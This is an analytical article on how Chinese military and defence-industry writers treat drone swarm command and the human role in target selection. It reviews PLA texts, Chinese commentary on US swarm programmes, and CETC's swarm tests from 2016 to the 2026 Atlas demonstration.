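# Chinese military writing on drone swarm command and the human role in swarm warfare

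## Swarms, the people who write about them, and the decisions in an attack

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate by exchanging data, without a person steering each one. Since about 2003, officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, and researchers at Chinese defence universities and state arms companies have published on how to command swarms in war. Some of this work has been tested in flight. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics company, flew 67 fixed-wing drones together in 2016. In January 2026 state television broadcast a test by a PLA university and, according to OODA Loop's *1 soldier, 200 drones*, said that a single soldier can control more than 200 drones.

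The word "control" is too broad to show how much of the choice of target these writers leave to a person when a swarm like that attacks. It applies to an operator who approves every attack and also to one who draws a box on a map, presses a button and waits.

### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Experts do not agree on a definition of a swarm. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) define it as robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a common goal. Communication between the machines matters more than their number. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found specialists who would accept two machines as a swarm and others who wanted at least forty. The US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, sets the minimum at three in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023).

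Light shows are the usual source of confusion about what counts as a swarm. Intel flew 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics, a record at the time, but an external computer commanded each one and the drones made no decisions themselves. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli would not count that as true swarming, since the behaviour looks collective without being collaborative. GAO treats light shows as a simple swarm mission. A Chinese company's 2017 show is harder to classify because its 1,108 drones could allegedly land themselves when they fell out of step with the group. Chinese media quoted military experts who thought the same technique could be used to carry weapons. A spectator could not have told the Intel and Chinese shows apart by watching. Chinese swarm footage poses the same problem because, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out, it is hard to tell whether a formation is a swarm without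 knowing the algorithms.

Groups of remotely flown drones fall outside the definition too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists does not count drones as a swarm if they neither communicate with each other nor adapt to their surroundings, whether a pilot or a program flies them. That excludes the drones that attacked Russian bases in Syria, which ran on lawnmower engines and followed fixed GPS coordinates. Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* compares them to wind-up toys carrying explosives. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025) cites a 2022 article in the Chinese magazine *Space Exploration* that describes the use of 13 small drones against a Russian base in Syria as a practical precedent for finding and fixing targets, even though drones following preset coordinates do not search for targets.

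A salvo of missiles fails the test for the same reason. Each missile flies to the aim point it received before launch, and if one falls short, the others do not take over its target. Missiles that shared data in flight and reassigned targets among themselves would pass the test, regardless of what their makers called them.

Some Chinese specialists draw the same distinction. Ditter quotes Wang Yingxun, a director at the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics, who contrasts the algorithms needed to coordinate a swarm with the "fixed script programs" of single drones. When CETC tested a launcher for up to 200 drones in 2021, Senior Colonel Wang Mingliang of the Air Force Command College said on television that the test was an important step towards a "true swarm", which implies that the PLA did not yet have one.

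### The steps of an attack

An attack by drones involves several decisions, and a person can take part in some and stay out of others.

| Step | What happens | Where a person can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Drones sweep an area with cameras, radar or radio receivers | Sets the area and the time limit |
| Detect | Sensor data reveal that something is there | Watches the images the drones send back |
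| Identify | Software or a person decides what the object is, for instance a truck or a radar | Confirms or rejects the label |
| Select the target | Someone, or the software, decides to attack this object or every object of this class | Picks the object, or lists the classes before launch |
| Assign a drone | The swarm matches its members to targets already on the list | Changes the match, or leaves it alone |
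| Authorise | The attack receives permission to go ahead | Approves each attack, or approves once for the whole swarm |
| Strike | The drone dives or releases its weapon | Calls it off, if the link (the data connection to the drones) still works |
| Assess | Drones or other sensors check the damage | Orders another attack, or stops |

Real attacks do not always follow this order. A commander can authorise everything before launch, in which case the step in the sixth row of the table comes before the step in the first. Software can also carry out several steps together within a second or so.

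Target selection and target assignment are the two decisions most easily confused. In one arrangement that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, a human operator decides which target to attack and authorises the swarm as a whole, and the drones then decide which of them should go, based on distance and payload. A Chinese engineer could truthfully write that this swarm "allocates targets autonomously", even though a person chose every target. Readers can just as easily assume that a person selected a target when software did. If an officer orders a swarm to attack any radar inside a given area, the officer has selected a class of objects, but the software decides which objects are radars and therefore which to attack.

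Two Chinese newspaper articles differ widely on which decisions people make in a swarm attack. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, summarise a 2019 article in which people are responsible for deployment, targeting, missions and the definition of success, and the weapons then carry out reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment on their own. If reconnaissance comes after targeting, the person has chosen either a target already known from other intelligence or a class of targets, without seeing what the swarm found. In the other article, from 2018, unmanned systems detect targets automatically and launch operations independently, based on the target's location, size and state. The machine therefore makes every decision from detection to strike, and people influence the attack only through rules written beforehand.

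### In, on and outside the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe the human role relative to a "loop", the cycle from observation to action. A human is in the loop when they control the drone or each attack needs their approval. A human is on the loop when they watch the drones act on preset instructions and step in where needed. A human is outside the loop when the drones interpret the commander's intent and carry out the task without human intervention.

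Writers use these terms differently. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body that develops swarm software, applies "man-in-the-loop" to a person who collaborates and supervises without controlling every action, which is on the loop by the definition above. Some PLA writers use "in the loop" only for full remote control. A source's label therefore proves little unless the reader knows which of the eight steps its author meant.

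Swarms make the labels slippery for a further reason. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that direct control of each robot in a large group is impossible and also self-defeating, so human control has to move up to the group. They describe several ways of doing that:

- An operator gives a simple order, such as to go to an area and look for a certain kind of object.
- An operator picks one behaviour from a library that programmers wrote in advance.
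- The drones recommend an action and a supervisor approves or refuses it.
- An operator sets limits of space and time and leaves the rest to the swarm. When the US Air Force began testing its Perdix microdrones, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone and had to learn to think in terms of "a box" instead.

Any of these could be described as "one person controls the swarm", but that person may well be in the loop under the approval scheme and may be out of the loop under the box once the drones have left.

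In March 2026 Chinese state media showed CETC's Atlas system going from reconnaissance to precision strike, with one command vehicle able to control up to 96 drones, as EurAsian Times (2026) reported. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) adds the company's claim that one person can control a swarm of that size, and quotes its engineers as saying on state television that "even with zero signal", the drones still know how to complete the mission together. Both claims can be true only if "control" means something different in each. With no signal, nobody can approve an attack or call one off, so a person who was on the loop at launch is no longer on it once the link fails. Any remaining control is in the instructions the drones already carry. The engineers' remark does not make clear whether "the mission" would then include choosing targets, or only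 flying on to ones that a person had already picked.

This is the main reason swarms trouble people who want humans to remain responsible for the use of force. According to *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, a scholarly article on military robotics, critics fear that swarms would undermine "meaningful human control" and that interactions among the robots, or between swarms, raise the risk of events nobody predicted. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli accept that some swarms could escape human control but deny that the technology makes this inevitable.

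### Intelligentized warfare

Most PLA writing on swarms is part of a larger theory about how war changes. In this theory, mechanized warfare replaced human muscle with engines, informatized warfare connected the machines through networks, and "intelligentized" warfare is the form the PLA expects artificial intelligence to bring next. (Some translators write "intelligent" or "intelligentised".) Xi Jinping told the PLA in October 2017 to speed up "military intelligentization", and the 2019 defence white paper described the new form of war as "on the horizon". In his report to the 2022 Party Congress, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces" (quoted in Erickson 2024).

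Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no consensus on a definition of intelligentized warfare. According to Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), PLA authors still disagreed about whether it breaks with informatized warfare or is only its highest stage. Chinese writers use separate words for "unmanned", "automatic" and "intelligent". Elsa Kania, writing for Brookings (2020), warns that a weapon can be unmanned, and to some degree automatic, without achieving real autonomy. An article about "unmanned" warfare therefore does not necessarily describe machines that select their own targets.

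### Who writes, and what their texts are worth

The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's highest research institute for military theory and publishes the journal *China Military Science*. The PLA's National Defense University (NDU) trains senior commanders. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is the PLA's leading technical university and publishes the journal *National Defense Technology*. The academies of the separate services rank below these three and include the Air Force Engineering University and the Naval University of Engineering. Officers from all these institutions also write for *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper.

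The defence industry publishes its own journals. Ditter traces *Weapon* and *Small Arms* to Norinco, the largest state arms company; *Ship Electronic Engineering* to the state shipbuilding group; and *Tactical Missile Technology* to a state missile and aerospace company. Dozens of institutes in the aviation and shipbuilding industries are probably also working on swarms. Universities outside the PLA with close defence ties write about them too. A 2020 report from the drone institute of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, for example, described CETC's tests of swarms launched from a truck and from a helicopter.

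Some of these texts are better evidence than others. Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, recommends a rule of thumb from the American research organisation CNA, which is that an authoritative PLA book tends to have principal editors, an editorial committee and a text coordinated by the relevant departments. Such a book is good evidence of what the PLA teaches. An essay in *PLA Daily* is weaker evidence because it shows only what an officer may argue in public. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, who drew 69 percent of their 52 articles from that newspaper, caution that such pieces may not represent policy, give technical problems little attention and may not match anything the PLA is building. A journal article on a control algorithm is strong evidence that somebody worked on the problem, often only in simulation, but weak evidence that any unit has the result. Television footage and company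 statements can establish that drones flew, but seldom what software controlled them, and neither proves that a swarm is in service. English-language reports add a distortion for foreign readers by quoting retired officers and academics more than senior commanders, a complaint by Mattis that Erickson reprints in *Observations on PLA Studies*.

### What the strategy textbooks leave out

The most authoritative open text on Chinese strategy is *The Science of Military Strategy*. The Academy of Military Sciences produced the 2013 edition and NDU the 2020 one. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words* series, a US Air Force translation project, presents the 2020 edition as a capstone document. Joel Wuthnow, in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, regards it as teaching material for officers of senior colonel rank and above, not as doctrine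 in itself, though its authors probably had access to classified guidance. A team under a lieutenant general coordinated all 25 chapters. The 2020 text has more on intelligentization than the 2017 version, including a call for "intelligentized equipment" in the navy and for unmanned support in logistics.

It says almost nothing about the human role. In a study that the China Aerospace Studies Institute published in April 2025, Chen and Stewart found that the 2013 and 2020 editions praise unmanned warfare but do not discuss the autonomy it would need. Chinese military writers discuss that autonomy in the journals instead.

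A book about strategy has little reason to explain who approves a drone's attack on a truck, so the omission is evidence of neither permission nor prohibition. The companion volume, *The Science of Campaigns*, might address the question, but its latest edition dated from 2006 when China Brief published Wuthnow's review in 2021. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, had also not released any formal policy on military artificial intelligence by April 2020, according to Brookings. Nearly all the open evidence on target selection therefore comes from less authoritative texts.

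One of those texts, an April 2019 article in *PLA Daily*, comes from the Academy of Military Sciences, which also produced the 2013 edition. In it, Yuan Yun and two co-authors wrote that the transfer of tactical command to AI, including target selection and permission to attack, was accelerating because machines react so much faster than people. Iida reports that they wanted intelligent systems to hold command authority in air defence, missile defence and network defence. All three are defensive tasks, unlike sending out a swarm to hunt for targets. They also wanted people to keep direct command, even at the tactical level, where political sensitivity is high, the objective is special or the environment is complex. A swarm attack on ships around Taiwan would arguably meet all three conditions.

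## How Chinese analysts read American swarm programmes

Much Chinese journal writing on swarms is commentary on American projects. Chinese technical journals published at least five articles about the US military's drone swarms between 2016 and 2018, including one by Jia Gaowei and Hou Zhongxi in NUDT's *National Defense Technology*. Later authors drew on this work, and they took lessons from the American projects mostly about hardware, networking and types of mission. They wrote less about who gives the orders and very little about who picks the targets.

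### Perdix, Gremlins and CODE

In a 2016 test, US fighters released 103 Perdix micro-drones. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Gremlins programme to develop drones that a larger aircraft could launch and recover in flight, and the CODE programme to develop drones that could keep cooperating when the enemy cut their communications.

*Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives each project one line in a table of foreign tests. It lists Perdix under surveillance, cyber attack and jamming, Gremlins under distributed air combat, and CODE as a swarm that combines reconnaissance and strike under heavy jamming. The CODE entry does not mention command, although one would most expect it there. The table dates CODE to 2014–2020 and ends Gremlins at 2018, although the DARPA notice cited for Gremlins announces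 demonstration flights for 2019.

*Analysis of Missile Observation, Interaction and Collaboration for UAV Swarm Application* (Li, Lyu et al., 2024), by researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, is briefer still. It lists the three projects alongside three others in a single sentence, and its only sources for that sentence are four Chinese digests published between 2016 and 2018.

In a December 2020 piece for China Military Online, which Ditter summarises, Senior Colonel Wu Minwen of NUDT cited CICADA, the US Navy's cheap disposable micro-drone. Wu argued that a swarm of thousands of such drones could lose hundreds without it mattering. Wu also cited the US Naval Research Laboratory's work on algorithms that keep long-endurance drones in the air for longer. Wu took this as a success for "algorithmization", which means handing large amounts of information to algorithms to give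 the swarm abilities beyond those of a human operator. But the example is weak support for giving machines more of the decisions in an attack, because an algorithm that extends flight time does not choose targets. Wu warned that an opponent might decipher the algorithms and proposed better encryption as the remedy.

A 2023 article in *Weapon*, the Norinco magazine, describes an American plan for a "drone swarm mothership". It says the US Navy began research in 2014 on a ship of 20,000 to 30,000 tons that would launch and recover drones, and that the idea failed because of bureaucracy and the difficulty of managing command and control on board. The article calls China's own progress "quite encouraging" by comparison, citing advances in electronic warfare, radar and long-range strike, none of which would solve the command problem.

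### Golden Horde and the one-operator missile team

Li and colleagues found no public case of missiles and drones fighting as one swarm, so they studied two American munitions projects as the nearest equivalents.

The US Air Force started Golden Horde in March 2019 to make existing bombs, missiles and decoys work together after launch. Li and colleagues write that the munitions receive information about targets, plan their own routes and coordinate the attack among themselves. In the third flight test, in May 2021, two F-16s released six small bombs at once. The bombs formed a network, changed targets in flight and timed their strikes together. This sounds like target assignment rather than target selection, but Li and colleagues do not make clear whether a person was involved in changing the targets. Later that year the Air Force moved the project into a simulated test environment called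 Colosseum.

The other project, the US Army's Missile Multiple Simultaneous Engagement Technologies (MSET), aimed to have one operator direct six loitering munitions (drones with a warhead that circle while they search and then dive) against four stationary and two moving targets. The Army wanted to expand this to more than 20 munitions and planned to finish development in 2024. Li and colleagues call MSET a human-in-the-loop weapon. That is easy to believe with six munitions, because one person could look at six targets and approve each attack, but harder to believe with 20. They do not say whether the label would still apply at that number.

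They also do not recommend the arrangement. They define an "intelligent missile" as one with partial or complete autonomy from detection to the final kill. Control over a missile in a swarm, they write, may come from a command centre in the rear or from a command node within the swarm, which leaves open whether any person is involved. They consider larger swarms harder to command and propose better decision-making software as the answer. Here they are fairly careful with the American evidence, noting that ALPHA, a program that beat a retired US Air Force colonel in simulated air combat, handled close combat by single drones and did not have to direct a swarm.

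### Mosaic warfare

DARPA put forward mosaic warfare in 2017. It would replace a few expensive aircraft or ships that each do many jobs with a larger number of cheap units that each do one or two, and recombine these as the fight requires. Li and colleagues are attracted by its effect on decisions. Many small units confront the enemy with several problems at once, which makes its decisions slower and worse, while software speeds up one's own.

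The term "mosaic warfare" spread quickly in Chinese journals. *Tactical Missile Technology* published an analysis of the American concept in 2019 and, in 2020, an article by Zou Liyan and Zhang Mingzhi that applied it to swarms of intelligent drones. In *Enlightenment and Development of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Abroad*, a paper led by the PLA Naval Research Institute, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2022) list mosaic warfare among their keywords and warn that future forces can expect to face coordinated attacks by intelligent swarms in overwhelming numbers.

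Some authors applied the concept to Chinese missions. *马赛克战背景下小型无人艇集群作战样式探析*, a paper on small unmanned boats in mosaic warfare, proposes three uses for them: air and missile defence, covert reconnaissance before a landing, and the defence of maritime rights with counterattack in self-defence. The last two match a possible landing on Taiwan and China's maritime disputes much more closely than they match anything in DARPA's original idea.

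Mosaic warfare emphasises fast decisions, but it does not require software to select targets. The software that chooses which units work together could assemble a force around a target that an officer has picked, or it could pick the target too.

### Eight drones against a destroyer

Ditter notes that PLA researchers also search American defence publications for weaknesses. Writing in the *Journal of Ordnance Equipment Engineering* in 2022, Guo Cui and co-authors from the PLA Navy's research institute cited a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School. According to them, in hundreds of simulations of eight drones attacking a destroyer with Aegis, the combat system that links a ship's radars and weapons, an average of 2.8 drones got through. They concluded that swarms can attack surface ships. A 2019 article in *People's Daily* had made a stronger claim, that American simulations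 had found Aegis unable to deal with swarm attacks.

*UAV Swarm Attack* (Balbuena, Casserly and colleagues, 2012), the original study, found that 3.82 of the eight drones hit the ship on average. Guo and co-authors' figure of 2.8 therefore understates a result that helped their case. They may have taken it from a retelling, as it was in print by January 2016, when the Military.com article *U.S. Navy Plans to Fly First Drone Swarm This Summer* (2016) gave it as the study's average. The figure also matches one of the study's results for a ship with better defences, though this may be a coincidence. When the students added radar decoys launched from the ship's own drone, hits fell by 26.4 percent, which works out at 2.81.

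Neither number is strong evidence. Eight students produced the study for a master's degree in systems engineering. They ran 500 simulations in Microsoft Excel, using public data and assumptions as placeholder values to keep the work unclassified. In the simulations, the ship had a 40 percent chance of detecting each drone at 1,000 metres, a distance a drone covers in about 14 seconds at 250 km/h. The study's inputs are also inconsistent. The Phalanx, the ship's rapid-fire gun, takes 1.25 seconds per firing cycle in one table and half a second in the later analysis.

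The students also limited the ship's defences to the Phalanx and smaller guns. They left out its missiles and 5-inch gun because they assumed that the drones would already be too close when the ship detected them and that firing near a port would endanger civilians. Adding more Phalanx mounts cut the average number of hits to 2.50, adding jamming as well cut it to 1.56, and adding decoys to both cut it to 1.12.

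A real attack in June 2025 supports part of this. Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026) describes how USS Thomas Hudner hit one drone with a missile at less than a mile. By then a second drone was too close for missiles, as the students had feared, but the third shot from the ship's 5-inch gun destroyed it a few hundred feet away. The model included neither type of weapon, though two drones are much easier to stop than eight.

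The more basic objection to the Chinese use of the study is that its drones exchanged no data and so were not a swarm. People steered four of the eight drones by radio, first from the shore and then from a fishing boat, and chose their targets. The other four resembled the Israeli Harpy, which loiters on a programmed pattern until it picks up a radar signal and then attacks the source. The attackers coordinated by agreeing when to launch. The study is therefore evidence that several small drones arriving together are hard to shoot down, but not that the drones need to communicate or that software should choose their targets.

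### Are the Chinese concepts copies?

Some of the evidence that China imitates American swarm programmes is strong. Elsa Kania, in China Brief's *Swarms at War* (2017), found that the PLA had closely followed DARPA's work on swarms, and that China seemed to be deliberately following large American flights with larger ones of its own. The numbers only partly fit this pattern. CETC flew 67 drones in November 2016, more than the 30 that the US Navy had planned to fly that summer but fewer than the 103 in the American Perdix flight. CETC passed Perdix in June 2017 with 119. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, writes in *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that large Chinese drones resemble the American MQ-9 Reaper and that PLA commentators often cite US operations as examples of success.

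In a 2021 article in *National Defense Technology*, Huang Xiaoyang and co-authors called American progress on swarms a "realistic threat" and used it to argue for faster work in China. The same year, Yu Xingqi and co-authors complained in *Ship Electronic Engineering* that Chinese researchers had concentrated on flying and controlling large formations while the Americans had moved on to swarms for combat missions. If they were right, China had been copying the most visible part of the American work, the number of drones in the air.

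However, the Institute for the Study of War cites a PLA-affiliated patent application on swarming from 2009, two years before the date Zhao and colleagues give for Perdix, the earliest American project they list. Kania also expected the PLA to diverge from the American path by concentrating on targeting expensive US weapons, especially aircraft carriers, and quoted the PLA's wish to "overtake around a corner", or get ahead by another route.

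The clearest difference concerns Taiwan. In 2020 Hu Hang and co-authors from NUDT described roles for swarms in each phase of an island landing. During the crossing, the drones would watch the enemy and the sea; during the landing, they would lure away or jam radars and strike hidden strongholds; afterwards, they would find targets for long-range weapons. In July 2021 state television showed an amphibious brigade flying a swarm of small rotary-wing drones at the head of a landing exercise. In 2024 Chen Huijie, a PLA engineer, and colleagues simulated a blockade of an island shaped roughly like Taiwan, using only unmanned systems. They found that beyond a certain number and variety, more or better drones did not necessarily improve the result.

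These plans differ on the human role. In Hu and co-authors' plan, the swarm reports small changes on the battlefield to a command post to inform its decisions, but Ditter's summary of the article does not mention any approval for the strikes on strongholds. Yue Lijun and co-authors, in a 2022 article on naval warfare, describe a much more centralised system than mosaic warfare, with a command ship that directs the unmanned systems and processes everything they find.

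By 2026 the PLA had its own reasons for continuing to pursue swarms. On 25 March *PLA Daily* argued that AI-driven swarms would be the next stage of unmanned combat, although the Institute for the Study of War points out that they had not been widely used in Ukraine or the Middle East. Another commentary that month cited American drones costing many millions of dollars to argue that unmanned war is not necessarily cheap. By then the US military had deployed LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, so imitating the Americans would have led the PLA towards cheap one-way drones that do not swarm.

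So imitation explains the vocabulary and the benchmarks fairly well. It explains much less about what the PLA wants swarms for.

### The American rule on human judgment

The Chinese authors could have borrowed the American policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Li and colleagues do not mention the directive, even where they call MSET a human-in-the-loop weapon, and no discussion of it appears in the many Chinese writings that Ditter summarises.

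Engineers writing about data links and seekers may have had no reason to mention policy, but the omission could mislead their readers. The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, so the human in MSET's loop was a choice about one weapon, which a Chinese reader could mistake for a general American rule. A reader who knows only that Golden Horde's bombs coordinate their own attack could just as easily conclude that the Americans no longer required human judgment.

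## The fixed-wing swarm flights of China Electronics Technology Group

CETC's flights are the obvious example of the Chinese research that Yu Xingqi and co-authors criticized in 2021 for concentrating on flying and controlling large formations. Between November 2016 and May 2018, the company announced three record flights of fixed-wing drones, with 67, 119 and 200 aircraft. In 2020, it launched small attack drones from a truck and from helicopters. Nearly everything known about these tests comes from company statements, state media and film released by CETC.

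In a Taiwanese air force journal, Chen Jinping and Xu Mingjing (2021) explain that a quadcopter is easier to position exactly and to program in advance because it can hover. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so it has to measure its own position and the distance and direction to the drones around it, and keep adjusting to avoid a collision. Close formation flight by 67 fixed-wing drones is therefore better evidence of a swarm than a light show with a thousand quadcopters, though the fixed-wing drones could still be following routes written beforehand.

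### 67 drones and an animated attack

CETC presented the first flight at the Zhuhai air show in November 2016, together with Tsinghua University and the company Poisson Technology ("Posong" in some English texts). According to Elsa Kania in China Brief, the drones controlled their formation autonomously and communicated over a network without a central node. In such a network, each drone passes data directly to others and the connections re-form when one drops out, so an enemy cannot stop the swarm by shooting down a lead drone.

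Chen and Xu give a longer list of what the 67 drones did, including taking off in formation, avoiding obstacles, detecting things cooperatively, watching a wide area and carrying out a "saturation strike", an attack by so many drones at once that the defences cannot cope. The drones probably did not carry out the strike. Kania describes a computer-generated sequence, shown by Chinese media at the time, in which the swarm hunts for an enemy missile launcher, dives on it and destroys it. Neither account describes a real drone hitting anything in 2016. Chen and Xu may have copied a list of what CETC wanted the swarm to do. Their article is also careless elsewhere, with one passage dating the first two flights to 2006 and 2007.

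The animation shows that CETC envisioned a swarm that finds its own way to a target and attacks it. It does not establish what role humans would play, because the sequence would look the same even if the animator had left out an officer who ordered the search for launchers or an operator who looked at the picture and approved the dive.

The PLA's research funding at the time may explain why the real flight focused on networking. In August 2016 its Equipment Development Department issued guidelines for early-stage research. Kania lists the topics under "bee swarm" drones as self-organising networks, monitoring and control, positioning, and resistance to jamming. Software to identify targets was a separate topic, tied to remote-sensing data. Kania does not say that this money paid for CETC's flights, but the work was divided in the same way, with swarm engineers keeping the drones together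 and others handling target recognition.

### 119 drones, then 200

The second record was announced in June 2017. China Daily's *China launches record-breaking drone swarm* reported that 119 drones made catapult-assisted take-offs and flew in formations. Chen, in *Chinese defence firm claims drone formation world record*, adds that they took off in several batches and notes that the state media report did not give the flight's place or date.

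Chen and Xu again give more detail, writing that the drones assembled in the air, practised "multi-target grouping" and closed in as a formation from several sides. The grouping is the closest any account of the early flights comes to mentioning targets. It presumably means that the swarm split up and each part headed for a different point. If the points stood for targets, this was target assignment, and someone or something had already chosen the targets.

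CETC's third record, the simultaneous launch of 200 fixed-wing drones, is harder to date. Yicai Global reported it on 16 May 2018 but did not say when the flight took place. The South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of 'suicide drones' launched from a truck and helicopters* and Tate's *China likely to deploy new multiple UAV launcher in near future*, written for the defence publisher Janes, both date it to November 2017. The War Zone's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box* places it four months after the June flight, which would be October. Four months looks like a rough count, so November is the better date, about six months before the announcement.

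The 2017 flight is the only CETC flight with a reported 200 drones in the air. Two later reports also mentioned 200 drones, which has led to some confusion about how many such tests there were, but both described the capacity of a launcher. In October 2020 the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that CETC's new system could launch "as many as 200 drones in one go", in a report carried by Army Recognition. In May 2021 state television reported the launcher for up to 200 drones that Senior Colonel Wang Mingliang called a step towards a "true swarm".

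Xinhua, the state news agency, named scouting and emergency communication as uses for the 200-drone swarm. It also mentioned "swarm-based decision making" without saying which decisions it meant. Yicai Global's summary of the report contains nothing about targets.

### The truck and helicopter test of 2020

In September 2020 the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology, a CETC research institute, tested loitering munitions. They looked like the CH-901, a Chinese model that is about 1.2 metres long and weighs nine kilograms. Most of what outsiders know about the test comes from a film that CETC released on 13 October.

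In the film, as The War Zone describes it, a six-wheeled military truck carries a launcher with 48 tubes. One helicopter fires a drone from a tube on its side, and another drops a tube from which a drone emerges. The drones then fly in formation while a person directs their movements on a touch screen. Their cameras scan the ground and zero in on mock targets. The largest formation that The War Zone could see had 11 drones, about a sixth as many as the one in 2016. The launch from moving vehicles and the attack at the end were new. A report from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, which Ditter quotes, called it the "first practical test" of a fixed-wing swarm for ground surveillance and precision strike.

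This is also the first of the flights with any report of how the drones got their targets. The Defense Post wrote that the operator reportedly "just designates the target" and the drones fly to it together without colliding. Tangermann, in *Brutal Chinese Weapon Launches Swarm of Explosive Suicide Drones*, wrote that troops on the ground identify the targets on a tablet. If these reports are right, a person selected each target and the swarm worked out only how to reach it.

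Tangermann, however, was retelling the South China Morning Post's article, which mentions a tablet only for directing the drones' movement. Tate, who also worked from the film, adds that the drones relayed their pictures to the operator. The operator most likely picked the targets, since live pictures and a touch screen would make that possible, but the use of a tablet to steer the formation does not prove it.

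The Global Times report describes a drone that makes its suicide attack "when it receives the order", which suggests human approval. It also quotes a prediction by Wei Dongxu, a Beijing-based military expert, that swarms would automatically identify and attack ships and coastal targets. This prediction does not really conflict with the earlier passage, which describes this kind of drone.

### The landing exercise of July 2021

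All of these flights were company tests. In July 2021 the PLA's 73rd Group Army, a combat formation based across the strait from Taiwan, used massed quadcopters, an estimated 40 to 50 of them, in the landing exercise that state television broadcast.

It is doubtful whether the drones were a swarm. Quadcopters can easily fly a prepared routine, and Wang's remark about a "true swarm" was only two months old. The exercise is good evidence that an ordinary unit was practising with many drones at once, but poor evidence of what the drones could do without their operators. Pictures of drones over a beach also cannot show who would have chosen their targets.

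### Swarm I and Swarm II

CETC has since turned the truck launcher into a product line. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, it presented the Swarm II, a ground vehicle that launches 48 fixed-wing drones. Ma Jun, reporting from the show for the Global Times (2024), calls its predecessor, the Swarm I, the first swarm system fit for practical combat use, and says that CETC introduced it at Zhuhai four years earlier. That date cannot be quite right, because the organisers postponed the 2020 show to the autumn of 2021. Ma may have been thinking of the 2020 film. The truck in the film had no public name, but 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong AI drone swarm*, which retells a South China Morning Post report, gives the Swarm I the same capacity as that truck, 48 drones, so the two are probably the same vehicle or closely related models.

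The War Zone's *Drone Swarm Launcher Truck Displayed At China's Big Arms Expo* (2022) reported that, before the 2022 show, state television previewed a light vehicle that could launch up to 18 drones and was made by a company other than CETC.

Ma's article describes the Swarm II operator's job in unusual detail. In a video at CETC's stand, the operator draws an area on a screen with a mouse, then sets the number of drones, their formation and the task, in this case "area search", from a menu. After the operator clicks to start the mission, the drones take off, line up side by side and scan the ground. They plan their own routes to leave no gaps, and nobody adjusts anything during the flight.

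This is very like the "box" of the Perdix planners, but it covers only the search. Ma compares the system to a strategy computer game in which the player picks the units and the target, and the program organises the attack. Later in the article, Ma describes future swarms that would send scouts ahead and then decide among themselves whether to evade, attack or use some drones as decoys. Ma's account of the video mentions no attack, so it is unclear whether a person would choose the target or the swarm would decide how to act once the Swarm II's search found something.

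### Atlas on the test range

On 25 March 2026 state television showed the Atlas system carrying out a search that did end in an attack. The system consists of the Swarm II vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. According to CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the testers set up three targets that looked alike. The system scouted them, "autonomously identified" one as a command vehicle, and only then opened its launcher. Once in the air, a drone locked on to the target and hit it.

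Software does more in this demonstration than in any of the earlier ones. If the report is accurate, software identified the vehicle, which may well have been the job of the person with the tablet in 2020. It is less clear who selected the target. The three vehicles were similar, so someone had presumably told the system beforehand to look for a command vehicle, unless its software ranks targets by importance. Zhang Wei, an engineer who comments on the footage, says that the swarm has identified the vehicle and that "next, we will carry out an autonomous strike". Zhang or a colleague may have had to give permission at that point, or Zhang may only have been explaining to viewers what would happen next.

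The test was also easy in some respects. CETC's system chose among three candidates on a range, while a real road would have civilian trucks on it. CCTV+ does not report how often the system chose correctly or whether the engineers had trained the software on the same mock-ups.

As in 2020, the largest figure is a capacity. One operator can control 96 drones, enough to fill two vehicles, but CCTV+ does not say how many flew that day, and its shot list includes an animation of a swarm. The vehicle releases one drone every three seconds to keep them apart, so emptying its 48 tubes takes almost two and a half minutes. In 2020, The War Zone had imagined this would take seconds. Crews can choose the launch order, for example reconnaissance drones first, or jammers ahead of the attack drones.

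State television's coverage describes the drones both as controlled by one person and as needing no signal. Its Chinese text on Atlas likens the single technician to someone holding nearly a hundred kites on one string. In the broadcast quoted by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, CETC's engineers add that the drones can "operate entirely on their own without human controls". The engineers may have meant only that the drones hold formation and avoid each other unaided, which CETC had been claiming since 2016.

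### Whether any of this is in service

In October 2020 a Chinese defence magazine predicted that CETC's truck system would soon enter service with the PLA, and Tate thought this likely. But a military insider told the South China Morning Post that the drones were still at an early stage, that nobody had solved the problem of jamming, and that the artificial intelligence reacted too slowly. The same year Hu Hang and co-authors at NUDT, whose plan for an island landing gave swarms a large role, wrote that Chinese swarm research was still "in the theoretical research stage" (quoted by Ditter).

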